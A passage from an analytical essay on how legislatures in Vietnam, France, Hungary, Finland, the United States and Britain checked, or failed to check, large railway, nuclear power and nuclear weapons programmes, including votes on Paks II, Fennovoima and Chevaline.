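The congress may have helped to delay the dam in 1986. In 1992 it produced a record protest and one vague clause, but the government then built the dam on the terms it had chosen.

### Vietnam refuses a railway

In 2010 the Vietnamese government asked the National Assembly to approve a 1,570-kilometre railway between Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City, with trains running at about 300 kilometres an hour. The case shows what a one-party legislature can do with a very large project, although a railway is not a high-risk technology in the way a dam or a reactor is. The official cost estimate was about $56 billion. Nguyen (2024), in *The Political Economy of Vietnam's North-South High-Speed Rail Project*, gives $60 billion, or two-thirds of the country's output in 2009, and reports that the party's Politburo and Central Committee had already approved the plan.

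Vietnamese deputies had much better access to criticism than the Chinese delegates of 1992. The press covered the dispute heatedly. The Assembly's own Economic Committee estimated the line would take at least 45 years to earn back its cost, according to the VUFO-NGO Resource Centre's *World Bank Will Not Fund Vietnam $56B Railway Project*. When newspapers printed parts of a World Bank official's remarks on the railway, the World Bank (2010) published the full transcript to clear up misunderstandings before the Assembly's debate. Deputies could compare the transport ministry's case with figures from people who did not want to build the line.

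On 19 June 2010 the Assembly voted on two versions of the resolution, and neither won half the votes, according to Báo Bình Dương's *National Assembly rejects express railway project* (2010). Foreign reporters could not attend, but two published counts are consistent if about 430 deputies took part. Nguyen gives 37 per cent for and 41 per cent against, while The Hanoist's newspaper column *Vietnam's gravy train derailed* (2010) gives 157 for and 178 against. The margin of 21 also matches what the deputy Duong Trung Quoc told the news agency AFP, whose report appears in bdnews24's *Vietnam legislature rejects bullet train in rare move*. With a total of about 430, more than a fifth of the deputies present must have voted neither way.

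Ben Kerkvliet, a scholar of Vietnamese politics, said in Viet Tan's *Vietnam legislature evolving, but still communist* (2010) that as far as he knew the Assembly had never before turned back a high-profile government project. It had withheld approval of the railway and asked for further study, but had not ruled the project out.

In November, according to DTiNews' *Transport Minister*, the minister told deputies that his ministry was continuing its railway feasibility study because the Assembly had not banned it. Nguyen Minh Thuyet, a deputy from Lang Son, accepted that the government had a right to study the railway but objected to any suggestion that the Assembly had given permission. The minister ended by promising to build the railway only with the Assembly's formal approval.

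That approval took another fourteen years. The Politburo endorsed railway development in February 2023, and the Central Committee voted for a 350-kilometre-an-hour line in September 2024. On 30 November the Assembly approved the project at about $67 billion. Báo Hải Phòng's *Investment policy for North-South high-speed railway project approved* (2024) reports 443 votes in favour from 454 deputies, or 97.6 per cent, while Vietnam Hoi Nhap's *US$67.3 billion high speed railway project sails through National Assembly* gives 92.48 per cent. The second figure equals 443 votes out of 479, so it probably counts absent members in the total.

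Deputies could have raised many of the old objections. Nguyen, writing shortly before the vote, cited forecasts that demand in 2050 would reach only 40 per cent of the line's capacity. The cost per kilometre was about $46 million, compared with $26 million for the Beijing–Shanghai line. The biggest change was that Vietnam could better afford the project, because its economy had grown so much that the cost was now about 16 per cent of annual output.

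### The Ninh Thuan nuclear plants

The same Assembly voted three times on two nuclear power plants planned for the southern province of Ninh Thuan. It approved them on 25 November 2009, according to Nhan Dan's *NA terminates Ninh Thuan nuclear power plant project*. Japanese contractors were to build one and Russian contractors the other, each with a capacity of about 2,000 megawatts.

By 2016 the estimated cost had doubled to 400 trillion dong, about $18 billion. The vice-chair of the Assembly's technology committee, cited by the anti-nuclear group WISE, said the expected price of the electricity had also risen, from a little over 4 US cents per kilowatt-hour to 8. On 22 November the Assembly ended the project, with 92 per cent of the vote in favour of ending it.

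The order of events suggests that the decision to cancel the nuclear plants, which the Assembly had once approved, was made before that vote. VnExpress' *Vietnam scraps nuclear power project as costs spiral* reports that the trade ministry proposed the cancellation on 10 November. State media announced the same day that the Communist Party had decided to drop the plants, according to DW's *Vietnam ditches nuclear power plans* (2016). The Assembly discussed the decision behind closed doors four days later. A government spokesman insisted that the reason was purely economic and unrelated to safety. He added that the government preferred to spend the money on roads and other infrastructure, and that the Russian and Japanese developers respected the decision.

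In November 2024 the Assembly reversed itself and agreed to restart the programme. A government strategy of March 2026 aims to complete both plants by 2035, according to World Nuclear Association's *Vietnam*.

| Date | What the government proposed | What the Assembly did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2009 | Build the nuclear plants | Approved |
| June 2010 | Build the railway, at $56 billion | Refused, with 37% for and 41% against |
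| November 2016 | Cancel the nuclear plants | Approved, with 92% for |
| November 2024 | Build the railway, at $67 billion | Approved, with 443 of 454 for |
| November 2024 | Restart the nuclear plants | Approved |

### Why delegates sometimes resist

The most common explanation in research on such legislatures is that leaders are divided. The political scientist Rory Truex compared Chinese legislation with the official plans for it to examine the common belief that authoritarian governments act quickly because nobody can obstruct them (abstract in NPC Observer's *Scholarship Highlight*, 2018). He found that 48 per cent of laws missed the planned period and about 12 per cent took more than ten years to pass (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Authoritarian gridlock*, 2018). He relates these differences to whether the ruling coalition is divided and whether a sudden burst of public attention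 pushes it to act. His main case is China's food safety law.

The long dispute over the Three Gorges dam fits the first part of this theory. The state could not settle it from the 1950s until after the crackdown of 1989, which silenced most critics and strengthened the dam's main advocate. But Truex measured how long laws take, and the legislature may not have caused a delay, since two ministries can hold up a bill for ten years before any delegate sees it.

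The State Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, often amends the executive's bills despite its reputation as a rubber stamp. Noble (2020) argues in *Authoritarian Amendments* that these changes can come from disputes that the cabinet has failed to settle. He combined statistics from several countries with detailed data and case studies from Russia.

An invented example shows how this might work. The transport and finance ministries disagree about a rail subsidy, and the cabinet sends the bill to parliament before they have settled it. The finance ministry then asks a friendly deputy to propose a smaller sum. The amendment passes, and to outsiders the deputies seem to have stood up to the government. In the British bills that Russell and colleagues traced, ministers often proposed amendments that other members had asked for. Crediting each amendment to its sponsor would therefore understate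 parliament's influence in Britain and overstate it in this example.

Factions may also value the parliamentary stage itself. As Noble describes it, members of a divided executive hide information from each other, and each has reason to doubt that the others will keep to a bargain. A formal review lets a ministry see what its rivals have put in a bill while there is still time to object. In another article, *Amending budget bills in the Russian State Duma*, Noble examined changes to spending figures between 2002 and 2016. He also considered two rival explanations, that deputies had real influence or that officials were merely updating old numbers.

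Schuler goes further on Vietnam in *United Front*, arguing that the Assembly exists mainly to show the public how strong the party is. Critical speeches by deputies, he says, are part of conflict within the regime and do not carry citizens' complaints to its leaders. In his view, such a legislature neither informs nor constrains the rulers. He opens with a case from November 2010, a few months after the railway vote, when a little-known deputy called for a vote of no confidence in the prime minister over a state-owned company's debts.

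The Hanoist had already read the railway vote as a sign of a growing rift in the regime, and the attack on the prime minister makes that reading more plausible. But the reasoning is still circular, because the Politburo and the Central Committee had approved the railway, and much of the evidence that leaders disagreed about it is the Assembly's refusal. The evidence from China is better because Shi and Ji report what individual leaders said before the vote. Those leaders had doubts about timing, silt and money, but they united behind the decision itself, and the legislature approved the dam.

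Money explains more of the Vietnamese record. The deputies who rejected the railway had approved the nuclear plants less than seven months earlier, under the same prime minister. The plants were originally priced at nearly $9 billion, about a tenth of national output, while the railway's price was two-thirds of output by the same measure. Opponents of the railway talked mainly about debt, and public debt already exceeded 47 per cent of output. Cost was also the stated reason for dropping the plants in 2016, and the railway passed easily once the country could better afford it.

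Fiscal strain does not always lead a legislature to refuse a project, however. The Chinese finance minister reported a deficit of about 21 billion yuan to the same session that approved the dam, according to *Staatshaushalt 1991 und Haushaltsentwurf 1992* (1992). The dam's official cost was about 15 per cent of state spending in 1991. Critics repeatedly pointed to the deficit. A shortage of money gives members a respectable way to oppose a project without questioning the party's rule, but they still need enough information to make the argument and enough freedom to vote on it.

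Vietnamese deputies had more of both in 2010. It is hard to say how far this amounts to independent power. The party controls who enters the Assembly. Before the 2026 election, according to Asia Times, a party-led front settled the list of candidates through three rounds of consultation. Deputies would clearly show independence if they voted no after united leaders had instructed them to vote yes, but they did not do this in any of these votes.

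The Assembly's refusal of the railway in 2010 can still count as a check, even if some deputies were acting for a faction, provided the government would otherwise have gone ahead. Five months later, the transport minister was still defending the railway before the Assembly and paying for studies of it. He is unlikely to have done so if his colleagues had quietly abandoned the project, so the deputies probably stopped the government from starting a railway it wanted to build.

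## Votes under a governing majority: France, Hungary and Finland

An elected government seldom needs the methods used to get the Three Gorges dam approved by China's congress. In a parliamentary system, the majority put the cabinet in office and usually wants to keep it there. A governing-party member who votes no opposes the people who allocate ministerial posts and, in many parties, places on the ballot.

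This party discipline can let a minority pass a programme. Suppose the governing party has 110 of a parliament's 200 seats. Of its members, 60 want a reactor and 50 do not, but all 110 agree to vote as most of them prefer. All 90 opposition members oppose the reactor. It passes by 110 to 90, although 140 of the 200 members do not want it.

Governments have other ways to win a vote when party discipline might fail. A confidence vote ties a bill to the government's survival, so members cannot defeat the bill without bringing down the government. Urgent procedure leaves members less time to read the papers, consult outside experts and find allies. When the measure is a treaty, a foreign government has already accepted the text, which makes bargaining over its clauses very difficult.

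France used a confidence procedure to fund its nuclear weapons. Hungary approved two Russian reactors through a treaty and a hurried vote, with a very large majority. Finland's parliament also could only approve or reject reactors that its government had already accepted, but it rejected a proposal in 1993.

### The French strike force

On 22 November 1960, the French National Assembly devoted a sitting to the law that would fund a nuclear strike force, though the law's title mentioned only "certain military equipment". Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral* (1960), the official record, shows that deputies debated and voted on a motion of censure against the government, not on the law itself. France had exploded its first atomic bomb that February, so deputies were too late to decide whether it should have one, but they could still have affected the money for turning a tested device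 into a usable force.

The government had invoked article 49.3 of the constitution. A version of the text reproduced in course material from Panthéon-Sorbonne, a Paris university, sets out the procedure as follows.

1. After discussion in the cabinet, the prime minister stakes the government's survival on a bill.
2. The bill counts as adopted unless deputies file a motion of censure within 24 hours.
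3. The Assembly votes on the motion no sooner than 48 hours after that.
4. The motion needs the support of a majority of all deputies, and the count includes only votes in favour of it.

If the motion passes, the bill falls and the government must resign.

The last rule means that deputies who abstain or stay away help the government. Suppose that in an assembly of 500, 190 deputies support a weapons bill, 230 oppose it and 80 would rather not take a side. In an ordinary vote the bill loses by 40. Under article 49.3 the opponents need 251 votes to stop it, so they fall 21 short and the bill becomes law with the support of 190 deputies.

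Some of the 230 may also drop out, because they would now be voting on whether to bring down the government. In 1960, deputies who disliked the strike force had to decide whether they disliked it enough to do that in the middle of the Algerian war. The government survived, and the strike force bill became law.

A prime minister who is sure of a majority has little reason to risk the government on a bill, so ministers who used Article 49.3 probably doubted that they would win an ordinary vote. This is not certain, because governments also use the article to cut short a long debate. If ministers did expect to lose, the article stopped deputies from rejecting the bill.

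Defenders of such rules argue that they protect a country from majorities that could defeat a government but never replace it, such as communists voting with conservatives. This is a fair argument about who should govern, but it is much weaker when applied to a single weapon or reactor, since people can agree that a programme is too dangerous without agreeing on anything else.

Under Article 49.3, an executive can also dominate a legislature without a majority of its own. In October 1989 Michel Rocard's Socialist government, which held fewer than half the seats, used it for the first reading of a bill on military equipment for 1990–93. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral* (1989), the deputy Bernard Pons and seventy colleagues filed the motion of censure. The motion failed because the other parties did not combine against the government. Since 2009, governments have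 been able to use the procedure only for budget and social security finance bills and one other bill per session, which still leaves room for a military programme.

An Assembly under this rule can question ministers, as it did in 1960 before the vote of censure. It had more say on the strike force than on the Messmer plan for nuclear reactors fourteen years later, which went ahead without a vote. But it could refuse the strike force only by censuring the government, which most deputies were unwilling to do.

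### Hungary approves Paks II

In January 2014 Hungary and Russia signed an agreement in Moscow for two new reactors, known as Paks II, at Paks, about 100 kilometres south of Budapest. Four Soviet-designed units have run there since the 1980s. According to the Warsaw research centre OSW (2014), the Hungarian government kept the visit and the signing quiet until the last minute. An election was three months away, and Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, was campaigning on lower energy prices. OSW expected the agreement to pass parliament without difficulty because Fidesz had a two-thirds majority.

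Hungary's parliament approved the Paks nuclear plant upgrade agreement on 6 February, about three weeks after it was signed, by 256 votes to 29 with two abstentions. The vote had been planned for a week later, but parliament brought it forward at Fidesz's request, according to The Orange Files' *Deal of the Century* (2014). The governing parties and the radical nationalist party Jobbik voted in favour. Daily News Hungary's *Parliament passes Paks nuclear plant upgrade agreement* reports that the Socialists, the green party LMP and several independents voted against, while the Democratic Coalition did not attend.

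Four LMP members sounded a siren through a megaphone. The environmental group Bellona (2014) reports that they had to leave the chamber for the rest of the day but could return for the vote.

Fidesz would almost certainly have won the vote after a longer debate. The haste matters more for its effect on what members and voters could find out before the election. BudaPost's *Parliament approves Paks nuclear deal* (2014) reported that Russia would lend up to €10 billion, or 80 per cent of the cost, and that the details of the credit were classified. The government did disclose the interest rates, which started below 4 per cent for the first eleven years and rose to 4.9 per cent in the last phase, as World Nuclear News' *Finance deal for new Paks units* reported on the day of the vote. One percentage point of interest on €10 billion is €100 million a year.

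Hungary's parliament approved the project before the loan agreement for most of its funding was final. TASS's *Hungary parliament endorses agreement with Russia on construction of reactors* reports that Anton Siluanov, Russia's finance minister, had said the terms were still under discussion. The two governments signed the loan agreement on 28 March, seven weeks after the vote, according to the project company's own history, Paks II's *Background of the project*.

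Hungary's parliament was in one respect better placed than Britain's had been with Concorde, because it voted before the state had signed the loan, while the British parliament received a treaty that was already in force. A parliament willing to refuse could have asked to see the final terms first, but Hungary's majority did not want to refuse, and the minority could not make it wait.

The government also chose Russia without inviting other bids. It argued that it needed no tender because the deal extended the 1966 agreement under which the Soviet Union supplied the original plant. The Jamestown Foundation's *Rosatom Lands Nuclear Energy Project in Hungary by Western Default* (2014) partly defends the choice on the grounds that Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, had no visible Western competitor. But a tender is the usual way to find out whether anyone else would compete, and without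 one members had no rival price to compare with Rosatom's.

### Who has constrained Paks II

In 2014 the plan was to open the first new unit in 2023, but builders did not pour the first concrete until February 2026. The delay began after parliament had approved everything the government asked for, so parliament was hardly the cause.

Some of the delay came from outside Hungary. Euratom, the European nuclear energy community, had to approve the fuel contract, and the European Commission the state aid, public money that might give the plant an unfair advantage. The Commission approved the aid in 2017. At the time, the government hoped to start work in 2018, according to PISM's *European Commission Gives Go-Ahead to Hungary’s Nuclear Power Plant Expansion*. The company did not apply for a construction licence until July 2020, so European scrutiny explains only part of the lost time. The Hungarian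 nuclear regulator took two years to issue the licence.

In September 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the Commission's approval of the aid. According to Digi24's *Noul guvern de la Budapesta îi pregătește lui Putin o lovitură* (2026), the court ruled that the Commission should have checked whether giving the contract directly to a Russian company complied with EU procurement law, but had not. Hungarian members of parliament could have questioned the lack of a tender eleven years earlier.

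The judgment did not stop the project. The Hungarian regulator allowed the first concrete two months later, and the builders poured it three months after that.

The most serious challenge to the project has come from voters. Péter Magyar, who had called its price too high during the campaign, won the April 2026 election and became prime minister in May. Twelve years after parliament approved the project, his nominee for economy and energy minister, István Kapitány, told a parliamentary hearing that there were secret contracts he and his colleagues had not yet studied.

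The new government ordered an audit of the contracts and the whole investment. By August Magyar was unhappy with the interim results and did not rule out a different contractor, according to Kommersant's *Атомной станции ставят блок* (2026). *Hungary weighs breaking with Rosatom as nuclear plant build tests Russian influence* (Digges, 2026) questions whether Hungary intends to break with Russia or only wants better terms. Both aims would look much the same from outside at this stage, since a threat to leave helps in bargaining only if the other side believes it.

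The Paks II contracts limit the Hungarian government's freedom to change course. World Nuclear News' *Work programme being planned for next year, as Paks II audit continues* (2026) quotes Attila Sagodi, the project company's chief executive, who expected to finish the audit by the end of the year. He said the construction contract binds everyone who signed it. Alexei Likhachev, Rosatom's director general, said the project could move only as fast as the client allowed. Both men have reasons to present the contract as they do, but their remarks are compatible, and Hungary can probably slow the work more easily than it can leave the project.

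Construction of Paks II was continuing as of mid-November 2026. Regulators and European institutions have affected when the plant will run, and the 2026 election may still affect how it runs or whether it runs at all. The 2014 parliamentary vote had no visible effect on any of these, and it gave the government a democratic mandate for a contract that its successor now wants to reopen.

### Finland's decision-in-principle

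Finland's Nuclear Energy Act, in force since 1988, requires a company to get political permission, called a decision-in-principle, before it can seek a licence to build a nuclear plant.

1. **Application.** The company describes the plant, its size and one or more possible sites, and supplies an assessment of its environmental effects.
2. **Safety opinion.** The Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority gives a preliminary opinion on whether the plant could meet safety requirements.
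3. **Municipal consent.** The council of the municipality that would host the plant says yes or no. If it says no, the cabinet cannot approve the application.
4. **Cabinet decision.** The cabinet decides whether the plant would serve the overall good of society.
5. **Parliamentary vote.** Parliament upholds or annuls a favourable decision but cannot amend it. An unfavourable decision ends the matter without a vote.

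The company then still needs a construction licence and later an operating licence, both from the cabinet.

The trade magazine Modern Power Systems described the Finnish parliament's 2002 vote as a formal ratification of the government's earlier decision. Finnish members could not rewrite the plan, just as Hungarian members could not rewrite the treaty with Russia. The two parliaments differed in how they used their power to reject the proposals.

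| Vote | Plant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | A fifth reactor | Rejected |
| May 2002 | A fifth reactor, Olkiluoto 3 | Approved, 107–92 |
| July 2010 | Olkiluoto 4 | Approved, 120–72 |
| July 2010 | Fennovoima's first plant | Approved, 121–71 |
| December 2014 | Fennovoima's plant, with a Russian reactor | Approved, 115–74 |

Parliament clearly checked the government in 1993, when it annulled the cabinet's decision to accept a new reactor. No company got permission for one until 2002. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Finland* attributes the different result that year to a political climate in Europe that had become much more favourable to nuclear power. Even then, eight members could have reversed the vote by changing sides.

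In 2010, Finland's parliament voted separately, on the same day, on applications for nuclear plants from the established utility TVO and the newcomer Fennovoima (Ministry of Employment and the Economy, *Parliament approves construction of two new nuclear power plant units*, 2010). Members could therefore have approved one plant and refused the other, which is impossible when a project is one entry in a national plan. The totals differed by a single vote on each side, so few members seem to have distinguished between the two applications.

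### Why Finnish members could vote no

Nuclear power divides Finnish parties internally, and governments have tolerated this division even among ministers. In September 2014 ministers voted 10 to 7 for Fennovoima's revised plan, according to The Moscow Times' *Finland Gives Nod to Russian-Backed Nuclear Plant* (2014). A cabinet that splits in public can hardly demand unity from its backbenchers. The same article predicted that most members of the four largest parties would support the plan, which treats the outcome as a matter of individual votes. After parliament had decided, Prime Minister Alexander Stubb called the plant "An issue which divides much and many", Global Construction Review reports.

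Finnish members could also reject a reactor without bringing down the government. Esko Aho's cabinet lost the reactor vote in 1993 and stayed in office until 1995. French deputies who wanted to stop the strike force had to bring down the government. The Finnish practice also suits coalitions, because parties that disagree about nuclear power can govern together if neither has to give way.

The Greens, however, gave up their place in the cabinet over the decision in 2014 and accused Stubb of subservience to Russia. Their departure did not stop the plant or bring down the coalition.

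### Fennovoima and Rosatom

In 2010 parliament approved Fennovoima's plan for a plant of 1,500 to 2,500 megawatts. The plan did not involve Russia, and the German energy company E.ON owned about a third of Fennovoima. E.ON then sold its stake. In March 2014 Rosatom bought a 34 per cent stake, and Fennovoima asked to build a Rosatom reactor of about 1,200 megawatts instead.

This was smaller than the plant in the original decision, as World Nuclear News' *Parliament approves Fennovoima's amendment* explains. Rosatom was also not on the 2010 list of possible partners, according to AFP's *Finland approves construction of nuclear plant by Russia* (2014). Because parliament had approved a particular kind of plant with particular partners, the government had to go back to it, which gave members another chance to refuse.

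Finnish MPs had ample warning about the Fennovoima nuclear plant. Russia had annexed Crimea in March 2014, and the EU had imposed sanctions and was urging its members to avoid energy deals with Russia. The Greens had just resigned over the project. A committee still backed the plant by 14 votes to 2, with Green and Centre members opposed, according to Radio Canada International's *Parliamentary committee greenlights Fennovoima nuclear plant in Finland* (2014). The full parliament approved it on 5 December. Support was only six votes lower than in 2010, though an election had changed the membership since then.

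Dalton (2014), in *Finland Approves Hanhikivi-1, Commercial Operation Scheduled In 10 Years*, reports that the approval required Finnish owners to hold at least 60 per cent of the shares. This kept Rosatom a minority owner but did not address the dependence that critics feared most, since Rosatom would still design and build the reactor. Finnish investors were also scarce. According to Fox Business' *Finland's lawmakers endorse building nuclear plant by Finnish-Russian consortium*, the state-controlled utility Fortum was ready to take 15 per cent, and the government was confident of finding others for the remaining 45 per cent.

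Fennovoima cancelled its contract with Rosatom in May 2022, about ten weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It cited long delays as well as the war. The plant should have been nearly ready by then, but it still had no construction licence.

Finland's approval of a project that depended on Russia is a problem for anyone who treats the country as the model of a working legislative check. Members approved the project even though they were free to refuse, knew the main objection and had a second opportunity. A check need not produce a good decision, but a country that designs such a vote presumably hopes for one. The 2014 vote also left the government's decision unchanged.

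The procedure limited the damage, mainly through the steps that followed the vote. Parliament had given permission without requiring anyone to build, and the safety authority had not finished its review for the construction licence. When the war began, the company could therefore abandon a building site rather than a half-built reactor. Olkiluoto 4, the other plant approved in 2010, was also never built, because TVO did not go ahead with it.

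### Finland gives up the vote

Finland's new Nuclear Energy Act removes the parliamentary step. Parliament passed it on 17 June 2026 by 126 votes to 61, with 12 members absent, according to the record of the sitting, Eduskunta's *Pöytäkirjan asiakohta PTK 69/2026 vp* (2026). This margin was larger than for any reactor in the table. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

*Valiokunnan mietintö TaVM 21/2026 vp* (2026), the Eduskunta economic committee's report on the bill, describes a new procedure in which the cabinet will make the decision-in-principle and parliament will receive it as a report. The responsible ministry will decide for plants with a thermal output of up to 50 megawatts. The decision will also become more general, because detailed study of the site and technology and the project's environmental impact assessment will move to later stages.

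The committee mainly argues that the old procedure deters investment. Developers want to build small reactors in series, some of them to heat cities, and they need room to change a project after its early stages. In Verkkouutiset's *Heikki Vestman*, a member of the governing National Coalition party argues that leaving the decision to the cabinet will speed up permits. This argument has some merit for small plants, because a parliament that has voted on a handful of large reactors since 1993 could not give the same attention to dozens of heating units. But that reason does not apply to large reactors, which the new law also removes from parliament's control.

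The committee answers that parliament will still decide what makes nuclear power acceptable, because it writes the law. The constitutional law committee also found the new procedure compatible with parliamentary government. But a general law gives members no vote on whether Rosatom, or a company with similar ties to a foreign state, should build the next plant, even if they pass excellent safety rules. The more general decision would also make a second vote like that of 2014 less likely even if parliament had kept its role, because a change of reactor might no longer conflict with what the cabinet had approved.

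Opponents complained in STT Info's *Vastalause*, a formal objection, that the government had drafted the bill with energy companies' interests in mind. The host municipality keeps its veto, so it will have a stronger legal right to refuse a reactor than parliament. A developer needs the municipality's consent before applying for a construction licence, and the municipality can also block a plant through its control of land-use planning.

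Estonia moved in the opposite direction in the same month. Its government proposed a law for the country's first nuclear plants that left decisions to the regulator and the cabinet. According to the Riigikogu, the Estonian parliament, members amended the bill to require parliament's approval for any decision to build a plant, then passed it by 63 votes to 10. Amending the government's bill was itself a check, but nobody yet knows how members will use the power they gained.

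### What made refusal cheaper in Finland

Party discipline explains much of the difference between Finland and Hungary, but discipline depends on how much a government stands to lose. The Finnish cabinet was judging applications from companies. When parliament refused one in 1993, a utility lost its project, but the defeat did little harm to the government. In Hungary, refusing would have meant repudiating an agreement that Orbán had just made in Moscow, shortly before an election. The French government had made its survival depend on the strike force.

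Finland's experience is therefore weaker evidence about state-run programmes than it may seem. A cabinet that owns the project, has promised it to an ally or has built its defence policy around it will be less willing to allow a free vote. For members to vote freely in such a case, the legislature might need a rule that separates the vote on the programme from confidence in the government.

The parties' strength in parliament mattered as well. No Finnish party had a majority, while the Fidesz alliance held two thirds of the seats. But coalitions do not guarantee free votes. The Dutch governing parties committed themselves to a railway in their coalition agreement before members had examined it, whereas Finnish coalitions left room for disagreement over reactors.

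France and Finland also treated abstentions differently. In France, a bill under article 49.3 passes unless a majority of all deputies votes for a no-confidence motion. In Finland, the government had to win a vote on the plant itself, so an abstention did not count in its favour.

Finnish members could also draw on decisions made outside the cabinet, because the safety authority had given its opinion and the municipality its consent before parliament voted. Hungarian members had only three weeks to examine an agreement whose finances were partly secret. More time would probably not have changed the vote of 256 to 29, but voters could have learned about the missing tender and the unfinished loan before the 2014 election.

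Three cases are too few to show how much each of these differences contributed. They do suggest that the power to amend is not essential, since Finland's parliament stopped a reactor without it. Members voted on the reactor separately and could reject it without bringing down their government. From 2027, Finnish members who object to a particular plant will have to change the law, persuade the cabinet or threaten to bring it down, much like the French deputies in 1960.

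## What legislators are told about secret programmes

Most members of the US Congress who voted to fund the first atomic bomb did not know that anyone was building one. They granted the money lawfully and were free to vote no, but legislators cannot refuse a programme they have never heard of. Members of the Finnish parliament, by contrast, knew a reactor's size, its owners and the safety authority's opinion of it before they voted.

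### Paying for the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, had cost approximately $2.2 billion by the end of the Second World War, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. At first the War Department paid for it with money that Congress had granted for broader purposes. According to Patterson's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), this money came from the budget of the Army Corps of Engineers and from "Expediting Production", a fund he supervised as the department's under secretary.

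By 1944 Manhattan Project officials feared that Germany was ahead in building an atomic bomb, and they needed more money than they could divert. They asked the leaders of Congress to hide new funding and discourage debate about it. Congress approved $800 million, more than a third of the project's eventual cost, under the heading "expediting production", as the reporter Catie Edmondson describes in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. She read the floor debates in both houses and found no question about that line.

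She counts seven or eight members who knew. Accounts differ on who they were. Two scholars of the period, Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, name the chairmen of four committees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* reports that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, recalled after the war that the leaders of both houses had known. Patterson's wartime memorandum supports Groves, as it mentions the secretary of war's talks with the Speaker of the House and "leaders".

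Those few members had little chance to judge what they heard. One senator got a telephone call an hour before the meeting and was told not to let even his staff know where he was going. Another, Elmer Thomas, later wrote that he had never heard of nuclear fission. The only experts in the room were the people asking for the money. The members who knew also helped keep the secret. When Speaker Sam Rayburn caught one of them talking to a reporter, he took the reporter aside and told him a good American would not write about it.

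The project employed about 120,000 people, so other members heard rumours of waste from their constituents. A Senate committee on war spending, led by Harry Truman, decided to visit the plant at Pasco in Washington state, but the War Department refused to allow it. In February 1945 Patterson asked a House subcommittee to let him move more money into the production fund. He told its members in closed session that the project had already cost $1.2 billion but declined to answer several other questions, and they raised no objection.

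Albert Engel, a Republican on the House subcommittee for military spending, was more persistent. Patterson met him and two colleagues on 24 February. He told them that he did not know the nature of the project himself, and reproached Engel for dictating a letter about it to a stenographer. Engel threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more. The House was due to debate the money within days, so Patterson recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy him "for the time being". Engel eventually saw the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, after Truman became president and approved the visit.

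Engel's leverage came from the threat of a public row just before a vote. It won him some information about roads and houses but had no visible effect on the project. The government had a strong case for telling few people, because it was at war with a country it believed was working on the same weapon. But it could still have given those few more than an hour's notice and a physicist of their own to consult. Aftergood (2014) argues that the project became a template for secret American programmes during and after the Cold War, including their hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress.

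### Chevaline

Britain kept a large nuclear programme from its parliament in peacetime. Chevaline was an improvement to Britain's submarine-launched Polaris missiles, meant to get their warheads past Soviet missile defences. A Conservative government adopted it in principle, and a Labour government made the main funding decision in 1974. Parliament heard about it on 24 January 1980, when the defence secretary, Francis Pym, announced that it would cost about £1,000 million and was close to completion. According to Hansard (1980), he was speaking in the first Commons debate on nuclear weapons for 15 years.

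Robert Sheldon, who chaired the Public Accounts Committee, the Commons committee that examines government spending, said in Hansard (1984) that Chevaline was expected in 1972 to cost £175 million. The final cost was £1,000 million, or £530 million in 1972 prices, so the real cost had tripled. In Hansard (1982), a minister instead put the initial estimate at £240 million, when the Labour government funded the project. Chevaline was also five years late.

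MPs had been voting money for Chevaline without knowing what it was for. The spending came under Vote 2, a broad heading in the defence estimates, as a minister confirmed (Hansard, 1980). Even after the announcement, Pym refused to give yearly figures, saying they would reveal the project's timetable (Hansard, 31 January). Two years later, the minister who gave the £240 million figure could not tell the House of Lords when Parliament had first heard of the project.

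The debate of January 1980 ended in a vote of 308 to 52 on a motion to adjourn the House. A government paper on Britain's future nuclear force later cited the result as support for the government's policy. One member objected that the motion had not mentioned any feature of defence policy (Hansard, 1980). The vote lent authority to a programme on which the government had already spent most of the money.

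The Public Accounts Committee did more. Sheldon told the House that his committee was concerned with financial control, not defence policy, and that spending such sums without accountability to Parliament was unacceptable. He said many people were offended that even cabinet members had not known. After its critical report, the committee began to receive information on defence projects with lifetime costs above £100 million. This came too late to affect Chevaline, which had been in service since the summer of 1982, but it gave members a way to notice similar projects in future.

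Parliament might well have approved Chevaline even if it had known about the programme earlier, since the leaders of both main parties had supported it in office. Earlier disclosure would more likely have affected the delays and the rising cost, which a committee could have questioned every year without discussing the missile's design.

The improvement in reporting has not been steady. The Public Accounts Committee's report on the defence ministry's 2024–25 accounts complained again that Parliament could not properly scrutinise nuclear spending, which had reached £10.9 billion, or 18 per cent of the defence budget, according to UK Defence Journal's *MPs press for scrutiny of rising nuclear spending*. British Pugwash's *The Compelling Case for Scrutiny of DNE* (2026), a campaigning paper, says that the ministry had sent Parliament a yearly update on its nuclear upgrades since 2011 but published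 none for 2023 or 2024.

### The committee with a right to know

After the war Congress arranged to get far better information about nuclear weapons than it had when it funded the first ones. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the programme under a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee it. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities. In 1954 Congress extended that duty to the defence department's work on atomic energy.

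The Congressional Research Service study describes a committee with unusual resources. It had nine members from each house and about 20 staff, at a time when the law limited most committees to four professionals and six clerks. Members could join it without giving up another committee post, and many stayed for years. It handled every bill on atomic energy, and its members negotiated the compromise when the two houses passed different versions. From 1951 the agency had to submit certain decisions to the committee, such as sharing secret nuclear data with other countries, and wait 30 days before acting.

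The legal right to information did not by itself produce vigorous oversight. The committee was fairly passive for its first three years, then began to press the agency hard in late 1949 under the same statute. The study attributes the committee's rise to personalities and circumstances as much as to its powers. The two intelligence committees that Congress set up in the 1970s also have a right to be "fully and currently informed", but they do not have the earlier committee's reputation for exceptional power.

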